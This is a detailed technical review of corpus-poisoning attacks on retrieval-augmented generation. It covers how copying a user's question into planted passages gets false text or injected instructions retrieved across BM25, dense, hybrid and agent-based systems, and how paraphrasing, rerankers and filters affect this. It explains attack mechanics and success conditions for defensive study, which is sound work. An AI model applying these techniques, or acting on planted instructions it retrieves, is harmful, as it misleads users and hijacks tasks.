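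Moving the question to the end lowered F1 by 0.01 on Natural Questions and 0.03 on MS MARCO. The paper gives no margins of error, but with 100 questions the standard error of an F1 near 0.89 could be as high as 0.03, so neither difference is firm evidence that position matters. Most of the benefit clearly doesn't depend on the question coming first, which is consistent with how Contriever averages the vectors of all tokens. Position could matter more in a retriever that takes its embedding from a single token at the start or end of the text, but the researchers did not report retrieval scores for moving the question in that kind of retriever.

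Contriever was published in 2022, so even the newest retriever in the experiment was about two years old when Zou and colleagues first posted the paper. The later conference version has the same retrieval figures as the version available in August 2024. These figures are the first measurement of this tactic in RAG, but they don't show how well it works on the retrievers developers choose today.

### A larger store

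To test whether a larger store would give the planted passages more competition, Zou and colleagues built one from all of English Wikipedia as of 20 December 2018. They split the articles into 100-word pieces, which gave 21,015,324 texts, and then planted five passages for each of the same target questions.

F1 was 0.95 for questions from Natural Questions, 1.0 for HotpotQA and 0.95 for MS MARCO. The Natural Questions score barely changed from 0.96, even though the store was nearly eight times as large. Most of the added texts were presumably about other subjects and so did not rank in the top five.

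For the MS MARCO questions, F1 rose from 0.89 to 0.95 in a store more than twice the size of the original, probably because the MS MARCO texts came from web search results and often addressed such questions directly, while an encyclopedia may have nothing as close. The number of genuine passages that closely match the question seems to matter more than the total number of texts. As with the other retrievers, the paper doesn't give the F1 of the false text alone in this store, so we can't tell how much the prefix contributed to the result.

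The tactic also worked when the copied text was a statement. In a fact-checking test based on FEVER, a public dataset of claims, the system had to decide whether the retrieved passages supported a given claim. The researchers put a copy of the claim at the front of each planted passage, and F1 over 100 claims was 0.98.

### Questions that the attacker did not target

Planted passages might also turn up in the results for other questions, which would make them more harmful and easier to notice. Zou and colleagues checked this with 1,000 random questions from Natural Questions that the attacker had not targeted. Planted passages with a copied question appeared in the top five results for three of these questions (0.3%) and changed none of the system's answers. Passages with a computed prefix affected 0.9% of the questions.

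Zou and colleagues give an example of such a spillover, in which the question "How many seasons are in Star Wars The Clone Wars?" retrieved a passage planted for "How many death stars are there in Star Wars?" Both questions begin with "How many" and are about Star Wars, so a passage that copies one also resembles the other.

The rate is low partly because the questions were drawn at random. Natural Questions covers many subjects, and most of the 1,000 questions had nothing in common with any target. The Star Wars case suggests that the rate would be higher among questions on the same subject as a target, especially in a small store such as a company's internal documents, where many users ask about the same few things.

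## Tests on other document collections and retrievers

Zou and colleagues used only dense retrievers and wrote each false text to fit the copied question before it. Later studies also tested retrievers that match words, unrelated text after the question, and collections with stronger genuine passages. Copying the question put a planted passage among the results for every query in some tests, but for only about a fifth of queries in others. In still other tests, planted passages took almost none of the places in the results. The subject of the text after the question and the strength of the genuine passages explain much of the difference, but none of these experiments varied all the likely causes together.

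### BM25, hybrid and dense search compared

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested copied queries on two small collections from BEIR, a public set of search benchmarks. SciFact has 5,183 documents and 300 queries, which are scientific claims averaging about 12 words. NFCorpus has 3,633 documents and 323 queries on medical subjects, averaging about three words. The team compared four retrievers:

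- BM25.
- Latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that reduces each text to a short vector (64 numbers here) based on which words tend to occur together in the collection.
- A hybrid of BM25 and LSA, which combines their two rankings.
- BGE-small, a dense retriever with 33 million parameters, scored by cosine similarity.

In the main condition, the team planted five passages per query, each consisting of the query followed by an instruction from a public collection of prompt injections. The instructions were unrelated to the queries, and the passages contained no false answers. The experiment covers only the search step and measures how well a copied query gets unrelated text retrieved.

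The table shows the share of queries with at least one planted passage in the top ten. It also shows ranking quality before and after planting, measured by nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top.

| Retriever | SciFact: planted passage in top ten | SciFact: ranking quality | NFCorpus: planted passage in top ten | NFCorpus: ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
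| BM25 | 100% | 0.662 → 0.255 | 87.6% | 0.308 → 0.181 |
| LSA | 100% | 0.295 → 0.119 | 82.4% | 0.221 → 0.131 |
| Hybrid | 100% | 0.465 → 0.183 | 91.0% | 0.267 → 0.160 |
| BGE-small | 100% | 0.713 → 0.271 | 98.8% | 0.345 → 0.205 |

Copying the question into a planted passage works on lexical retrievers as well as dense ones, as expected from the BM25 formula. BGE-small was best at ranking the original documents, but it returned planted passages at least as often as the other three retrievers.

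BM25 missed the planted passages for 12.4% of the NFCorpus queries, even though a copy matches every word. A genuine document that repeats a rare word several times can score higher on that word than a passage that contains it once, and a query of two or three words has few others to make up the difference. Few genuine documents contain all the words of a 12-word claim, so the copy has a much larger advantage on SciFact. Some NFCorpus queries may also contain words that occur nowhere in the original collection. Sung and colleagues kept BM25's vocabulary fixed when they added the planted passages, so those words would add nothing to the score. Their results do not separate these two causes.

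On NFCorpus, hybrid search returned a planted passage for more queries than BM25 or LSA did alone. The hybrid in this study used reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a passage 1 / (60 + rank) for each of the two lists and adds the results. Under this method, a genuine passage that ranks fairly well in both lists can outrank one that does well in only one. A passage that ranks first in BM25 but does not appear in the LSA list scores 1/61, or about 0.016, while a genuine passage that ranks twentieth in both scores 2/80, or 0.025. But a copied query raises the planted passage in both lists, and a passage that ranks first in both gets the highest possible score, about 0.033.

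### One planted passage or five

Sung and colleagues repeated the hybrid test with fewer planted passages per query:

| Planted passages per query | SciFact: planted passage in top ten | SciFact: ranking quality | NFCorpus: planted passage in top ten | NFCorpus: ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.465 | – | 0.267 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.328 | 88.9% | 0.230 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.232 | 90.7% | 0.186 |
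| 5 | 100% | 0.183 | 91.0% | 0.160 |

One passage reached the top ten almost as often as five did. The extra passages mostly pushed genuine documents down the list. This supports the earlier reading of Zou and colleagues' results, that the number of planted passages retrieved is a separate matter from the chance of retrieving at least one.

A top ten is easier to enter than the top five used in most other experiments, but the drop in ranking quality suggests that this made little difference on SciFact. A relevant document at rank r scores 1 / log2(r + 1), so moving the only relevant document from first to second place cuts a query's score from 1 to 0.63. One planted passage lowered the average score on SciFact by 29%. A passage in eighth place could not have caused that drop, because it would not move the seven documents above it, so the planted passage must usually have been at or near the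 top of the list.

### What the added text changes

The team also planted copies of the query with nothing after them. On SciFact, adding the unrelated instruction to these copies changed the ranking quality by 0.002 or less with every retriever. On NFCorpus, adding it raised the quality by 0.004 with BM25, 0.038 with the hybrid, 0.045 with LSA and 0.068 with BGE-small. The planted passages therefore did less damage on NFCorpus when they included the instruction.

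This pattern fits how the retrievers calculate their scores. In BM25, words that are not in the query affect the score only through the passage's length, and the added text made almost no difference. In LSA and BGE-small, every word can change the passage's vector. NFCorpus's short queries also make up less of the passage. Three words in front of a 30-word text are 9% of the total, while 12 words are 29%.

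Another control replaced the instruction with excerpts from documents in the same collection that shared no words with the query, cut to the instruction's length. On NFCorpus, the share of queries with a planted passage in the top ten was lower with these excerpts than with the instructions, by 13.3 percentage points for LSA and 3.4 points for the hybrid. This is probably because LSA had learned its 64 dimensions from medical documents, so medical text on another subject moved the vector a long way, while the instruction contained few words that LSA could use. Sung and colleagues conclude that retrieval depends on which text is added, but not on whether that text is a malicious instruction.

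In the token-averaging example, unrelated text scores low even with the question in front, but BGE-small returned such passages more often than that would suggest. In a real encoder, the beginning of a passage may count for more than its share of the tokens, or unrelated texts may have fairly high similarity scores even without the question. Sung and colleagues did not report the scores, so their results can't show which of these happened.

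### Planting for many queries at once

In the tests so far, the collection contained planted passages for only one query at a time. Sung and colleagues also planted five passages for every query at once. This added 1,500 passages to SciFact (22% of the enlarged collection) and 1,615 to NFCorpus (31%).

Passages planted for one query also turned up in the results for others. With LSA on NFCorpus, the top ten results contained an average of 7.2 planted passages, at most five of which could have been written for the query. At least one planted passage appeared for 96.6% of the queries, but one written for that query appeared for only 80.5%. Zou and colleagues had found almost no such spillover in a store of 2.7 million texts on all subjects. The new result supports the concern that spillover would be much more common in a small store on one subject, although few attackers could supply a fifth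 or more of a store's contents.

With BM25 on NFCorpus, the share of queries for which one of their own planted passages reached the top ten rose from 87.6% to 97.2% when the team added passages for other queries. This rise is hard to explain because BM25's statistics were fixed, so the added passages could only have lowered a passage's rank. Tied scores may have decided some of the rankings, for instance for queries whose words BM25 did not recognise. This makes the BM25 figures for NFCorpus less certain.

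### Copying only some of the query's words

An attacker who can't predict the whole query may still guess some of its words. To test this case, Sung and colleagues planted passages that contained two or four words from the query instead of the whole query. They drew the words at random from the query's key words, leaving out very common words, words of one or two letters and words that did not occur in the original collection. They planted five passages per query and used the hybrid retriever.

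| Queries | Words copied | Average share of key words copied | Planted passage in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, all 300 | 2 | 27.8% | 50.7% |
| SciFact, all 300 | 4 | 55.3% | 94.0% |
| SciFact, 162 long queries | 2 | 19.9% | 39.5% |
| SciFact, 162 long queries | 4 | 39.7% | 89.5% |
| NFCorpus, all 323 | 2 | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| NFCorpus, all 323 | 4 | 97.4% | 90.1% |

The NFCorpus rows are a poor test of partial knowledge of the query, because NFCorpus queries average only 2.5 key words and two words covered the whole query in 57.6% of cases. The long SciFact queries, with at least eight key words each, are a better test. Copying four of their words, about 40% of the total, brought a planted passage into the top ten for 89.5% of the queries. Copying the whole query verbatim did so for all of them.

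On this collection, a few shared words give much of the benefit without the full sentence. BM25's formula implies this, and BM25 supplies half of the hybrid ranking. The team did not repeat the test with BGE-small, so the results don't show how a modern dense retriever would treat a few copied words.

Collection size probably matters more for a partial copy of the query than for a full one. Among 5,183 documents, few will contain the same four words from a claim. In a collection of several million, many more would, and some would also contain the rest of the claim's words. An attacker would then need to guess more of the query to outrank them. This is an inference, since Sung and colleagues ran the test only on the two small collections.

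### One planted passage in eleven collections

Copying the query worked much less well in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. The researchers took 100 queries from each of eleven BEIR collections, including SciFact, NFCorpus and the three that Zou and colleagues used. For each query they planted one passage and recorded whether it reached the top five. The retriever was gte-modernbert-base, a dense model with 139 million parameters, and it ranked passages by cosine similarity.

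The researchers used query copying as a baseline for their method. The text after the prefix was the same instruction to the language model for every query in every collection, and it was unrelated to their subjects. Without a prefix, this text never reached the top five in any of the eleven collections, so any success with the copied query was due to the copy. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, many false texts ranked highly without the copied query.

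The researchers call the gains from copying the query modest. They report recall of only around 20% on ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments. They show the results for copied queries on the other ten collections only in a plot, without numbers.

ArguAna is a poor guide to the other collections because its queries are whole arguments that average 193 words, while the average elsewhere is between 3 and 18 words. The plot covers prefixes of up to 20 tokens, and the researchers note that copied queries gained less from longer prefixes than their own method did. This suggests that they cut the copy to a set number of tokens. If so, the prefix on ArguAna contained at most about a tenth of a typical query, and the 20% applies to a partial copy. Most queries in the other collections would fit within the same limit.

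Copying the question worked better in two other tests in the paper. On a store of emails, the copy brought the planted email into the top five every time in four of five tasks. In a test on Natural Questions, a single planted passage contained misinformation about the question instead of a general instruction. With the question copied in front, the system gave the attacker's answer 58% of the time, so the passage must have reached the language model for roughly that share of questions or more.

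### Measuring the competition

To find out why some queries were harder to attack, the same researchers measured corpus competition, here the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine document. They did this only for their own method, not for copied queries. On MS MARCO, competition was 0.82 for the queries where their method failed and averaged 0.75 where it succeeded. On NFCorpus, it was only about 0.64, and their method never failed.

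This result is partly true by definition, because competition is the score that a planted passage has to beat. The measurement also shows that competition varies enough between queries to decide whether a planted passage is retrieved. If competition had been similar for all queries, the failures would have come from differences in the planted passages' own scores.

The number of documents had little effect on success. With ten-token prefixes, the researchers' method reached the top five for 99.8% of the queries on FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents, and for 100% on the much smaller NFCorpus. The researchers describe MS MARCO, another large collection, as equally vulnerable, but their success rate there was 74%. MS MARCO was also the hardest of the three collections in Zou and colleagues' experiment with copied questions. The directness of its web pages would explain both results.

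The threshold applies to any planted passage, so strong competition should also make copied queries less effective. But how easy a collection is to attack can depend on the prefix. NFCorpus was the easiest collection to attack for a method with fixed-length prefixes, yet Sung and colleagues found it harder than SciFact to attack with copied queries. A copied query is only as long as the user's question, and a three-word prefix may not be enough to outweigh a long unrelated text, even against weak competition.

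### Adding better genuine passages

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, directly changed the competition that planted passages faced for retrieval. They first repeated the black-box attack from *PoisonedRAG* on 100 newly chosen questions from each of five datasets, using false texts that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, helped to write. The system retrieved five passages using Contriever with cosine similarity.

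Retrieval F1 was 0.96 on Natural Questions, 1.00 on HotpotQA and 0.93 on MS MARCO, close to the original results. It was 0.96 on BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions, and 0.95 on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. The original result therefore holds with different questions and a different model writing the texts. Zhang and colleagues did not test the false texts without the question, so they did not measure how much copying the question contributed.

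They then had GPT-4o-mini write either five or thirty extra texts supporting the correct answer to each target question, and added them to the store. The table shows the range of F1 scores across the five datasets, for false texts and for two kinds of instruction placed after the copied question.

| Text after the copied question | Original stores | With 5 extra genuine texts | With 30 extra genuine texts |
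|---|---|---|---|
| False text about the question | 0.93–1.00 | 0.44–0.57 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Instruction to give the attacker's answer | 0.84–1.00 | 0.08–0.27 | 0.02–0.08 |
| Instruction to refuse to answer | 0.62–0.96 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.00–0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues see adding more correct text to a store as a simple layer of defence, since it reduces the effect of planted passages without needing to detect them. But according to their description of the five-text version, they also put the target question in front of the extra texts, so genuine and planted passages had the same prefix.

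The copied question gives a passage an advantage over texts that lack it, but the advantage largely disappears when the competing texts have it too. If five planted and five genuine passages with the same prefix competed for five places, an even draw would give the planted ones half the places. The average F1 over the five datasets was 0.50. With thirty genuine passages, an even draw would give the planted ones 5/35, or 14%, of the places, and the average was 20%.

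An operator could do the same for questions it can predict. An FAQ page that puts each answer under the exact wording of its question has the same structure as the added texts. But Zhang and colleagues wrote their texts for the specific questions under attack, and most stores will not contain five such texts for an arbitrary question. Their expanded stores therefore show what happens under much stronger competition than is typical.

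The table also shows how much the subject of the text matters. With five extra genuine texts, false texts about the question averaged 0.50, instructions to give the attacker's answer averaged 0.19, and instructions to refuse averaged 0.03. The instructions to give an answer were partly on the subject because they referred to the target question. The refusal tests used a separate set of questions, which makes their figures slightly less comparable, but the difference is too large for that to be the main reason. In the original stores, the same change of text lowered the average far less, because a passage could lose some similarity and still outrank most of the genuine passages.

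### Three dense retrievers

Zhang and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions tests with the two other dense retrievers from *PoisonedRAG*. When a false text followed the question, F1 varied little between retrievers. It ranged from 0.96 to 1.00 in the original store, from 0.48 to 0.53 with five extra genuine texts, and from 0.19 to 0.21 with thirty.

The choice of retriever mattered much more for instructions to give the attacker's answer. With five extra genuine texts, F1 was 0.20 on Contriever, 0.50 on the version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, and 0.56 on ANCE. Contriever may dilute the question more because it averages all the token vectors, while ANCE uses the vector of one token. But both versions of Contriever average in the same way, so the extra training on search questions must have changed how much weight the encoder gives to the copied question or to the instruction.

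A result for off-topic text on one dense retriever may therefore not hold for another. All three models are several years old. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* tests its own method on eight embedding models, some of them recent and commercial, but does not test copied queries on them.

### Rerankers and filters

Many search systems pass their first results to a neural ranking model, or reranker. This is often a cross-encoder, which processes the question and a passage together as one text instead of comparing a separate vector for each. In principle, it can detect that a passage repeats the question without answering it.

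The evidence on copied queries and cross-encoders comes from the older ranking studies. Chen and colleagues put queries in front of MS MARCO passages and ranked the results with a cross-encoder based on MiniLM, the model family used in the earlier *Order-Disorder* experiment. For each of 1,000 queries, they altered five passages from ranks 51 to 100 and the bottom five from a list of about a thousand. They report that the altered passages rose notably in rank, as they had expected, but lost fluency. The passages became less predictable to a language model, especially those from the bottom of the list.

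This cross-encoder did not learn to lower a passage's score for repeating the query. But the passages were existing documents, most of them poor matches for the query. A planted passage containing false text about the question should be harder for a reranker to reject, since it appears to answer the question. This is an inference, because *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* lists reranking and hybrid search as untested, and Sung and colleagues tested hybrid search but no cross-encoder.

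Sung and colleagues tried a simpler kind of reranking, maximal marginal relevance, which favours results that differ from those already chosen and so should work against five nearly identical passages. Ranking quality on SciFact rose from 0.183 to 0.234, but the share of queries with a planted passage in the top ten stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91.0% on NFCorpus. The method picks the most relevant passage before it considers variety, so it can remove duplicates and still keep the first copy.

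They also tested a filter that rejects any passage containing nearly all of the query's words, with rarer words counting for more. At a threshold of 95%, it removed every planted passage with a full copy of the query, as expected from a rule that looks for such copying. Without an attack, the filter reduced ranking quality slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440. On NFCorpus, ranking quality fell from 0.267 to 0.134, because a good document about a short query, such as one with two words, usually contains all of its words, so word overlap alone can't distinguish it from a planted copy.

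### Why the results disagree

The number of planted passages probably doesn't explain the low figure on ArguAna. When Sung and colleagues varied the number, one passage reached the top ten nearly as often as five. They used a hybrid retriever on small collections, but Zou and colleagues also found high recall with a single passage on a dense retriever. Planting five passages mainly affects how many genuine passages remain in the results.

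Off-topic text makes a planted passage less likely to be retrieved, but a copied query can still get it retrieved if the genuine documents are not close matches. In Zhang and colleagues' expanded stores, replacing the false text with an instruction removed most of the planted passages from the top five. In Sung and colleagues' test, passages with off-topic instructions still reached the top ten for nearly every query on BGE-small.

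The evidence on competition also comes from experiments, but Zhang and colleagues used artificial competitors that shared the prefix. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* found an effect in the same direction without such competitors, but only for a different kind of prefix. How strongly ordinary variation in competition affects copied questions can so far only be inferred from these two results.

The embedding model is the least settled of the possible causes. Zhang and colleagues tested three older models and showed that the choice of model can matter for off-topic text. Nobody in these studies ran copied queries on both gte-modernbert-base and BGE-small with the same added text, so the difference between their results could come from the models or from the text. Both studies used SciFact and NFCorpus, but one counted the top five results and the other the top ten, and the instructions differed.

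The 20% on ArguAna has at least three possible explanations. The copy was probably incomplete, the instruction had nothing to do with the debates, and a collection of arguments is likely to contain several close matches for any one of them. An experiment that copied the full query, or put a false text on the same subject after it, would show which of these matters most. Until then, the 20% is weak evidence about a planted passage that copies a short question in full and then answers it falsely. Zou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested that kind of passage most directly, and in their tests it failed mainly when several genuine passages opened with the same question.

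## What happens when the user words the question differently

In nearly all the tests so far, the user asked exactly the question that the attacker had copied. Real users may word it differently. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions, planted passages still took most of the top five places. The results were more mixed in systems where a language model wrote its own searches.

The text that the system searches for can differ from the copied question for three reasons:

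- **Paraphrase:** the user asks the same thing in other words.
- **Rewriting:** the system changes the user's question before it searches. A chatbot may expand the follow-up "And who runs it now?" into a full question. An agent, which is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as search, often writes its own search terms.
- **Related question:** the user wants to know something else about the same subject.

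The false text still answers a paraphrased question, and usually a rewritten one. It does not answer a related question, so it may not help the attacker even if the retriever returns the planted passage.

### Which words survive

Zou and colleagues give "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as an example of a target question and "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?" as a possible paraphrase. The paraphrase keeps four of the original six words ("who", "the", "of" and "OpenAI") and replaces "CEO" with three words that do not occur in the copied question. Of the four shared words, only "OpenAI" is rare enough to add much to a BM25 score.

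The 41-word false text from the earlier example, which contains "OpenAI" twice and "CEO" once, shows how much of the gain is lost. This estimate treats the two words as equally rare and leaves out common words and the added length. For the original question, the copy raises the text's score by 0.375 for "CEO" and 0.196 for "OpenAI", both as multiples of the rarity weight. For the paraphrase, only the 0.196 remains, about a third of the original gain. A genuine passage that spells out "chief executive officer" now also gets credit for three words that the copy lacks.

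The copied question keeps nearly all of its benefit under other rewordings, such as "OpenAI CEO", because both informative words remain and BM25 ignores their order. The same is true of a question with a different meaning, such as "When did the CEO of OpenAI take over?", which also contains both words. The copied question therefore helps more with this related question than with the paraphrase that asks for the same fact.

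A dense retriever should handle the paraphrase better, since its encoder can learn that "CEO" and "Chief Executive Officer" mean the same. The averaging model from earlier gives a rough idea of the loss. It had a 9-token question in front of a 41-token false text, and a cosine of 0.6 between the two. Now let the user ask a paraphrase that is just as close to the false text, and write s for the cosine between the paraphrase and the original question. The planted passage then scores

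(9s + 41 × 0.6) / 46.96

| Cosine between paraphrase and original question | Score of the planted passage |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (exact copy) | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 |
| False text without the question | 0.60 |

Each drop of 0.1 in s lowers the planted passage's score by only about 0.02, because the copied question makes up less than a fifth of the passage. Even when s is 0.7, the prefix keeps about half of its gain. But a small drop in score can be enough to keep the passage out of the top five. If the fifth-best genuine passage scores 0.68, as in the earlier example, the planted passage is retrieved when s is 0.9 but not when s is 0.7. In practice, rewording the question would also raise or lower the genuine passages' scores.

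### GPT-4's paraphrases

Zou and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence. A system could reword every question before searching, so that the search no longer uses the wording the attacker prepared for. GPT-4 wrote five paraphrases of each target question, or 500 per dataset. The planted passages were unchanged, so they still began with the original question, and the other settings were the same as in the main experiment. The researchers did not reword the texts in the store because of the computation it would take.

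The test works equally well as a simulation of users who phrase the question in their own way:

| Measure | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval F1, original question | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Retrieval F1, paraphrased question | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Attack success rate, original question | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Attack success rate, paraphrased question | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

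The average number of genuine passages in the top five rose from 0.2 to 0.85 on Natural Questions and from 0.55 to 1.5 on MS MARCO, so planted passages still outnumbered genuine ones on both datasets. Planted passages lost more places on MS MARCO, which fits the earlier evidence that its genuine passages compete more strongly. With stronger competition, a small drop in a planted passage's score is more likely to push it out of the top five.

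HotpotQA is again a poor test of the copied question, because nearly all its false texts reached the top five without the question. Attack success still fell by six percentage points while F1 stayed at 1.0, so the drop must have come after retrieval, either from the model's answers or from how the researchers counted them. Some of the drop in attack success on the other two datasets may have the same cause, so F1 is a better measure of how rewording affects retrieval.

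The attack succeeded on about 87% of the paraphrased questions from Natural Questions and 79% of those from MS MARCO. As before, these rates are a rough lower bound on how often at least one planted passage was retrieved.

Rewording the question hurt the white-box prefix less than it hurt the copied question, even though the researchers had computed the prefix for the original wording. The prefix's F1 fell from 1.0 to 0.94 on Natural Questions and from 0.94 to 0.80 on MS MARCO, so its lead over the copied question grew to 0.11 and 0.10. An attacker who can't predict the wording would gain more from access to the retriever than the main experiment suggests.

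Zou and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing is not an effective defence, and their figures support this for the questions they tested. How well the result applies to real users depends on how far their wording strays from the original question. Paraphrases vary a lot. The one in the OpenAI example replaces one of the two informative words. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* gives a much milder example, in which a question about opening a US bank account from home is changed to begin "Would it be feasible for me to establish" and keeps 20 of its original 23 words. In that study, paraphrasing lowered the hit rate by less than 10% on most datasets, but the test used prefixes computed by the researchers, not copied questions.

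### A study that found a much larger drop

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Confundo*. They trained a language model to write planted texts that keep working when the question is reworded, and compared it with four existing attacks, including the one from *PoisonedRAG*. The existing attacks already succeeded less often than the new method, and paraphrasing the question reduced their success by a further 40–50%. This appears to contradict the results of Zou and colleagues, in which attack success fell by 6% to 13% of its original value.

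The 40–50% refers to attack success, so it combines losses in retrieval with losses in the answer. It is probably a share of the original rate rather than a drop in percentage points, but Hu and colleagues do not specify. Their introduction describes the same result as a reduction "by half", which suggests a share. Also, the best of the four existing attacks succeeded on 54% of the questions about the Harry Potter books when the user kept the exact wording, so a drop of 40 to 50 points would leave it with 4% to 14% and reduce the weaker attacks to almost nothing. The evidence for percentage points is that Hu and colleagues give the loss for their own method as 7%, and in a closely related test its success fell by seven points, from 88% to 81%.

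A bigger problem is that the comparison may not have tested copied questions at all. Hu and colleagues print an example text for each attack, using a target question about which house has the Quaffle, a ball in Quidditch. Their *PoisonedRAG* text describes a Gryffindor player fumbling a pass and the Slytherin team taking possession, but it does not contain the question. If the other *PoisonedRAG* texts were like this one, the comparison tested false text without the copied question in front.

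The rest of the set-up also made the attack harder. Each question had one planted text instead of five, and the system retrieved three passages. The researchers placed the planted text inside a longer document, which the system split into 128-token pieces before storing them. A split could fall in the middle of the planted text, and each piece could also contain unrelated material that weakened its match to the question. Under these conditions, a planted text may barely rank high enough to be retrieved with the original wording, so a small change in the question can stop it from being retrieved.

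The study therefore suggests that attacks can fail more easily in a realistic system than in *PoisonedRAG*'s test, but it does not show that a copied question loses half its effect when the user rephrases it.

### Planted code that never contained the question

A study of code search found the opposite, also without copying users' questions into the planted text. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) studied systems that retrieve example code before a language model writes new code. They planted 85 pieces of code, each for one task that a user might request, such as downloading a log file. They made each piece by adding a security flaw to ordinary code for the task.

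The planted code in this construction matches the user's request because it performs the requested task and keeps the function names and comments that belong to that task. The construction doesn't copy the request into the code. The attacker knows what the user will want the program to do, but may not know how the user will word the request.

Gadey and colleagues tested 85 planted passages in a store with 12,053 genuine entries. A dense retriever selected candidates, and a cross-encoder chose the final three. With the original requests, each planted passage was among the three entries retrieved for its task. After the researchers paraphrased every request, all 85 passages still made the final three, although the average similarity between a request and its planted passage fell from 0.772 to 0.724.

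A rewording can therefore lower the similarity score without changing which passages the system retrieves. The loss of 0.05 is larger than most of the losses in the averaging example, but the planted passages evidently still scored higher than the genuine entries. Gadey and colleagues do not report the genuine entries' scores, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The perfect score shows that being on the right subject can be enough for a planted text to be retrieved, but it may make this look easier than it is. Each planted piece of code was paired with a request written to describe what that code does, so the two already matched closely. The nearest parallel among the question-answering datasets is HotpotQA, where the planted text also fitted the question so well that the wording hardly mattered.

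### When the system writes its own search

An agent's search terms can differ from the user's question much more than a paraphrase does. Zou and colleagues tested their planted passages on an agent that writes down what it needs to find out, searches, reads the results and then decides whether to search again. In one example, it needs the number of episodes in a television season but searches only for "Chicago Fire Season 4", with no mention of episodes.

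| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG, original question | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Standard RAG, paraphrased question | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Agent that writes its own searches | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The attack success rate, which is how often a system gave the attacker's answer, was far lower for the agent than for the standard system, even when the standard system received a paraphrase. The biggest drop was on HotpotQA, where paraphrasing had made almost no difference. HotpotQA questions draw on several Wikipedia articles, so an agent is likely to split them and look up one fact at a time. A planted passage that answers the whole question has little advantage in a search for one part of it, and Wikipedia probably has an article on that part.

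This explanation is an inference, because Zou and colleagues report only the success rates for the agent, not how often it retrieved the planted passages. An agent also reasons over several sets of results, so it has more chances to find the correct answer or to fail to reach any answer. Some of the drop may therefore have nothing to do with the search terms.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* reports retrieval results for agents that rewrite the question. The researchers used a public collection of emails from Enron, a former energy company. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write ten questions based on one employee's emails, such as "What is the process for handling missing deals reported by brokers?" Each user request included one of these questions and asked the agent to, for example, summarise the relevant emails or draft a reply. The agents often reworded the question before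 searching, sometimes substantially.

For each question, the researchers planted one email with the question copied in front of instructions to the agent. They ran five tasks, each with different instructions, on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In four tasks, the planted email reached the top five every time with both models. In the fifth, where the user asked the agent to write and send a reply, the planted email reached the top five in 56% of runs with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o-mini.

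The researchers attribute the failures to the text after the question. They think a copied question adds only a little similarity to the agent's version of the query, which is not enough when the rest of the email has very little in common with that query. The similarity scores fit this account. They averaged 0.70 in the task with the failures, where the agent found the email about half the time, and between 0.73 and 0.78 in the other tasks. When a computed prefix replaced the question, the average in the difficult task rose to 0.77 and the email always reached the top five.

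The user's request also differed from task to task, and the agents may have changed the question more when writing a reply than when summarising. The researchers did not run the same tasks with the original question as the search text, which would have shown how many failures came from the rewriting. With only ten questions, one or two difficult ones could also explain much of the difference.

Rewriting the question did not by itself stop the planted passage from being retrieved in this test, even though the copied question was followed by an instruction rather than an answer. A false text about the subject of the question should do better, since the agent's search terms will normally name that subject. The weaker results with Zou and colleagues' agent don't rule this out, because the task, store and measure were different. The email collection also covered only one person's work, so it may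 have contained fewer competing passages than Wikipedia does for a general-knowledge question.

### Related questions

If a passage containing a copied question is still retrieved when the user rewords that question, it may also be retrieved when people ask something else, because a retriever that places paraphrases close together tends to do the same with questions on the same subject. In Zou and colleagues' test with random questions, planted passages turned up for only 0.3% of them.

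Gadey and colleagues tested requests closer to the attacker's subject, using 50 programming tasks from a public security benchmark. The tasks involved the same types of security flaw as the planted code but did not correspond to any particular entry in the store. For eight of them (16%), the three results included a planted piece of code.

The two rates are not directly comparable, because Zou and colleagues' store was over 200 times as large and program code for different tasks can have a lot in common. But the Star Wars example and the tests on small medical and scientific collections suggested a difference in the same direction.

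### Can an attacker know the wording?

The main practical objection to these experiments is that an attacker does not know what users will type. This is one of Hu and colleagues' two criticisms of earlier work; the other is that the systems tested did not split documents into pieces. They assume that users rarely phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected.

In some cases, the wording of the user's question is fairly easy to predict. Short factual questions have only a few natural forms. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* reports that queries average 6.0 words in MS MARCO and 9.2 in Natural Questions, compared with 17.6 in HotpotQA. People may also copy a question from an organisation's published list of frequently asked questions. Some chat tools display suggested questions, and a user who clicks on one sends exactly that text. A script may also send the system the same question every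 day.

Short questions are easier to guess, but a wrong guess can also lower the planted passage's chance of retrieval more, because one changed word is a larger share of a six-word question than of an eighteen-word one. Paraphrasing hurt the attack most on the shortest questions, although the strong competition on MS MARCO could explain this equally well.

Published questions have a similar drawback for the attacker, because the most predictable questions are often ones that a genuine passage already answers well. If a company's help page prints a question above its answer, the store probably contains a genuine passage that opens with that exact question, so copying the question gives the planted passage little advantage over it. The genuine passage would take only one of the five places, but the model would then see the correct answer next to the false one.

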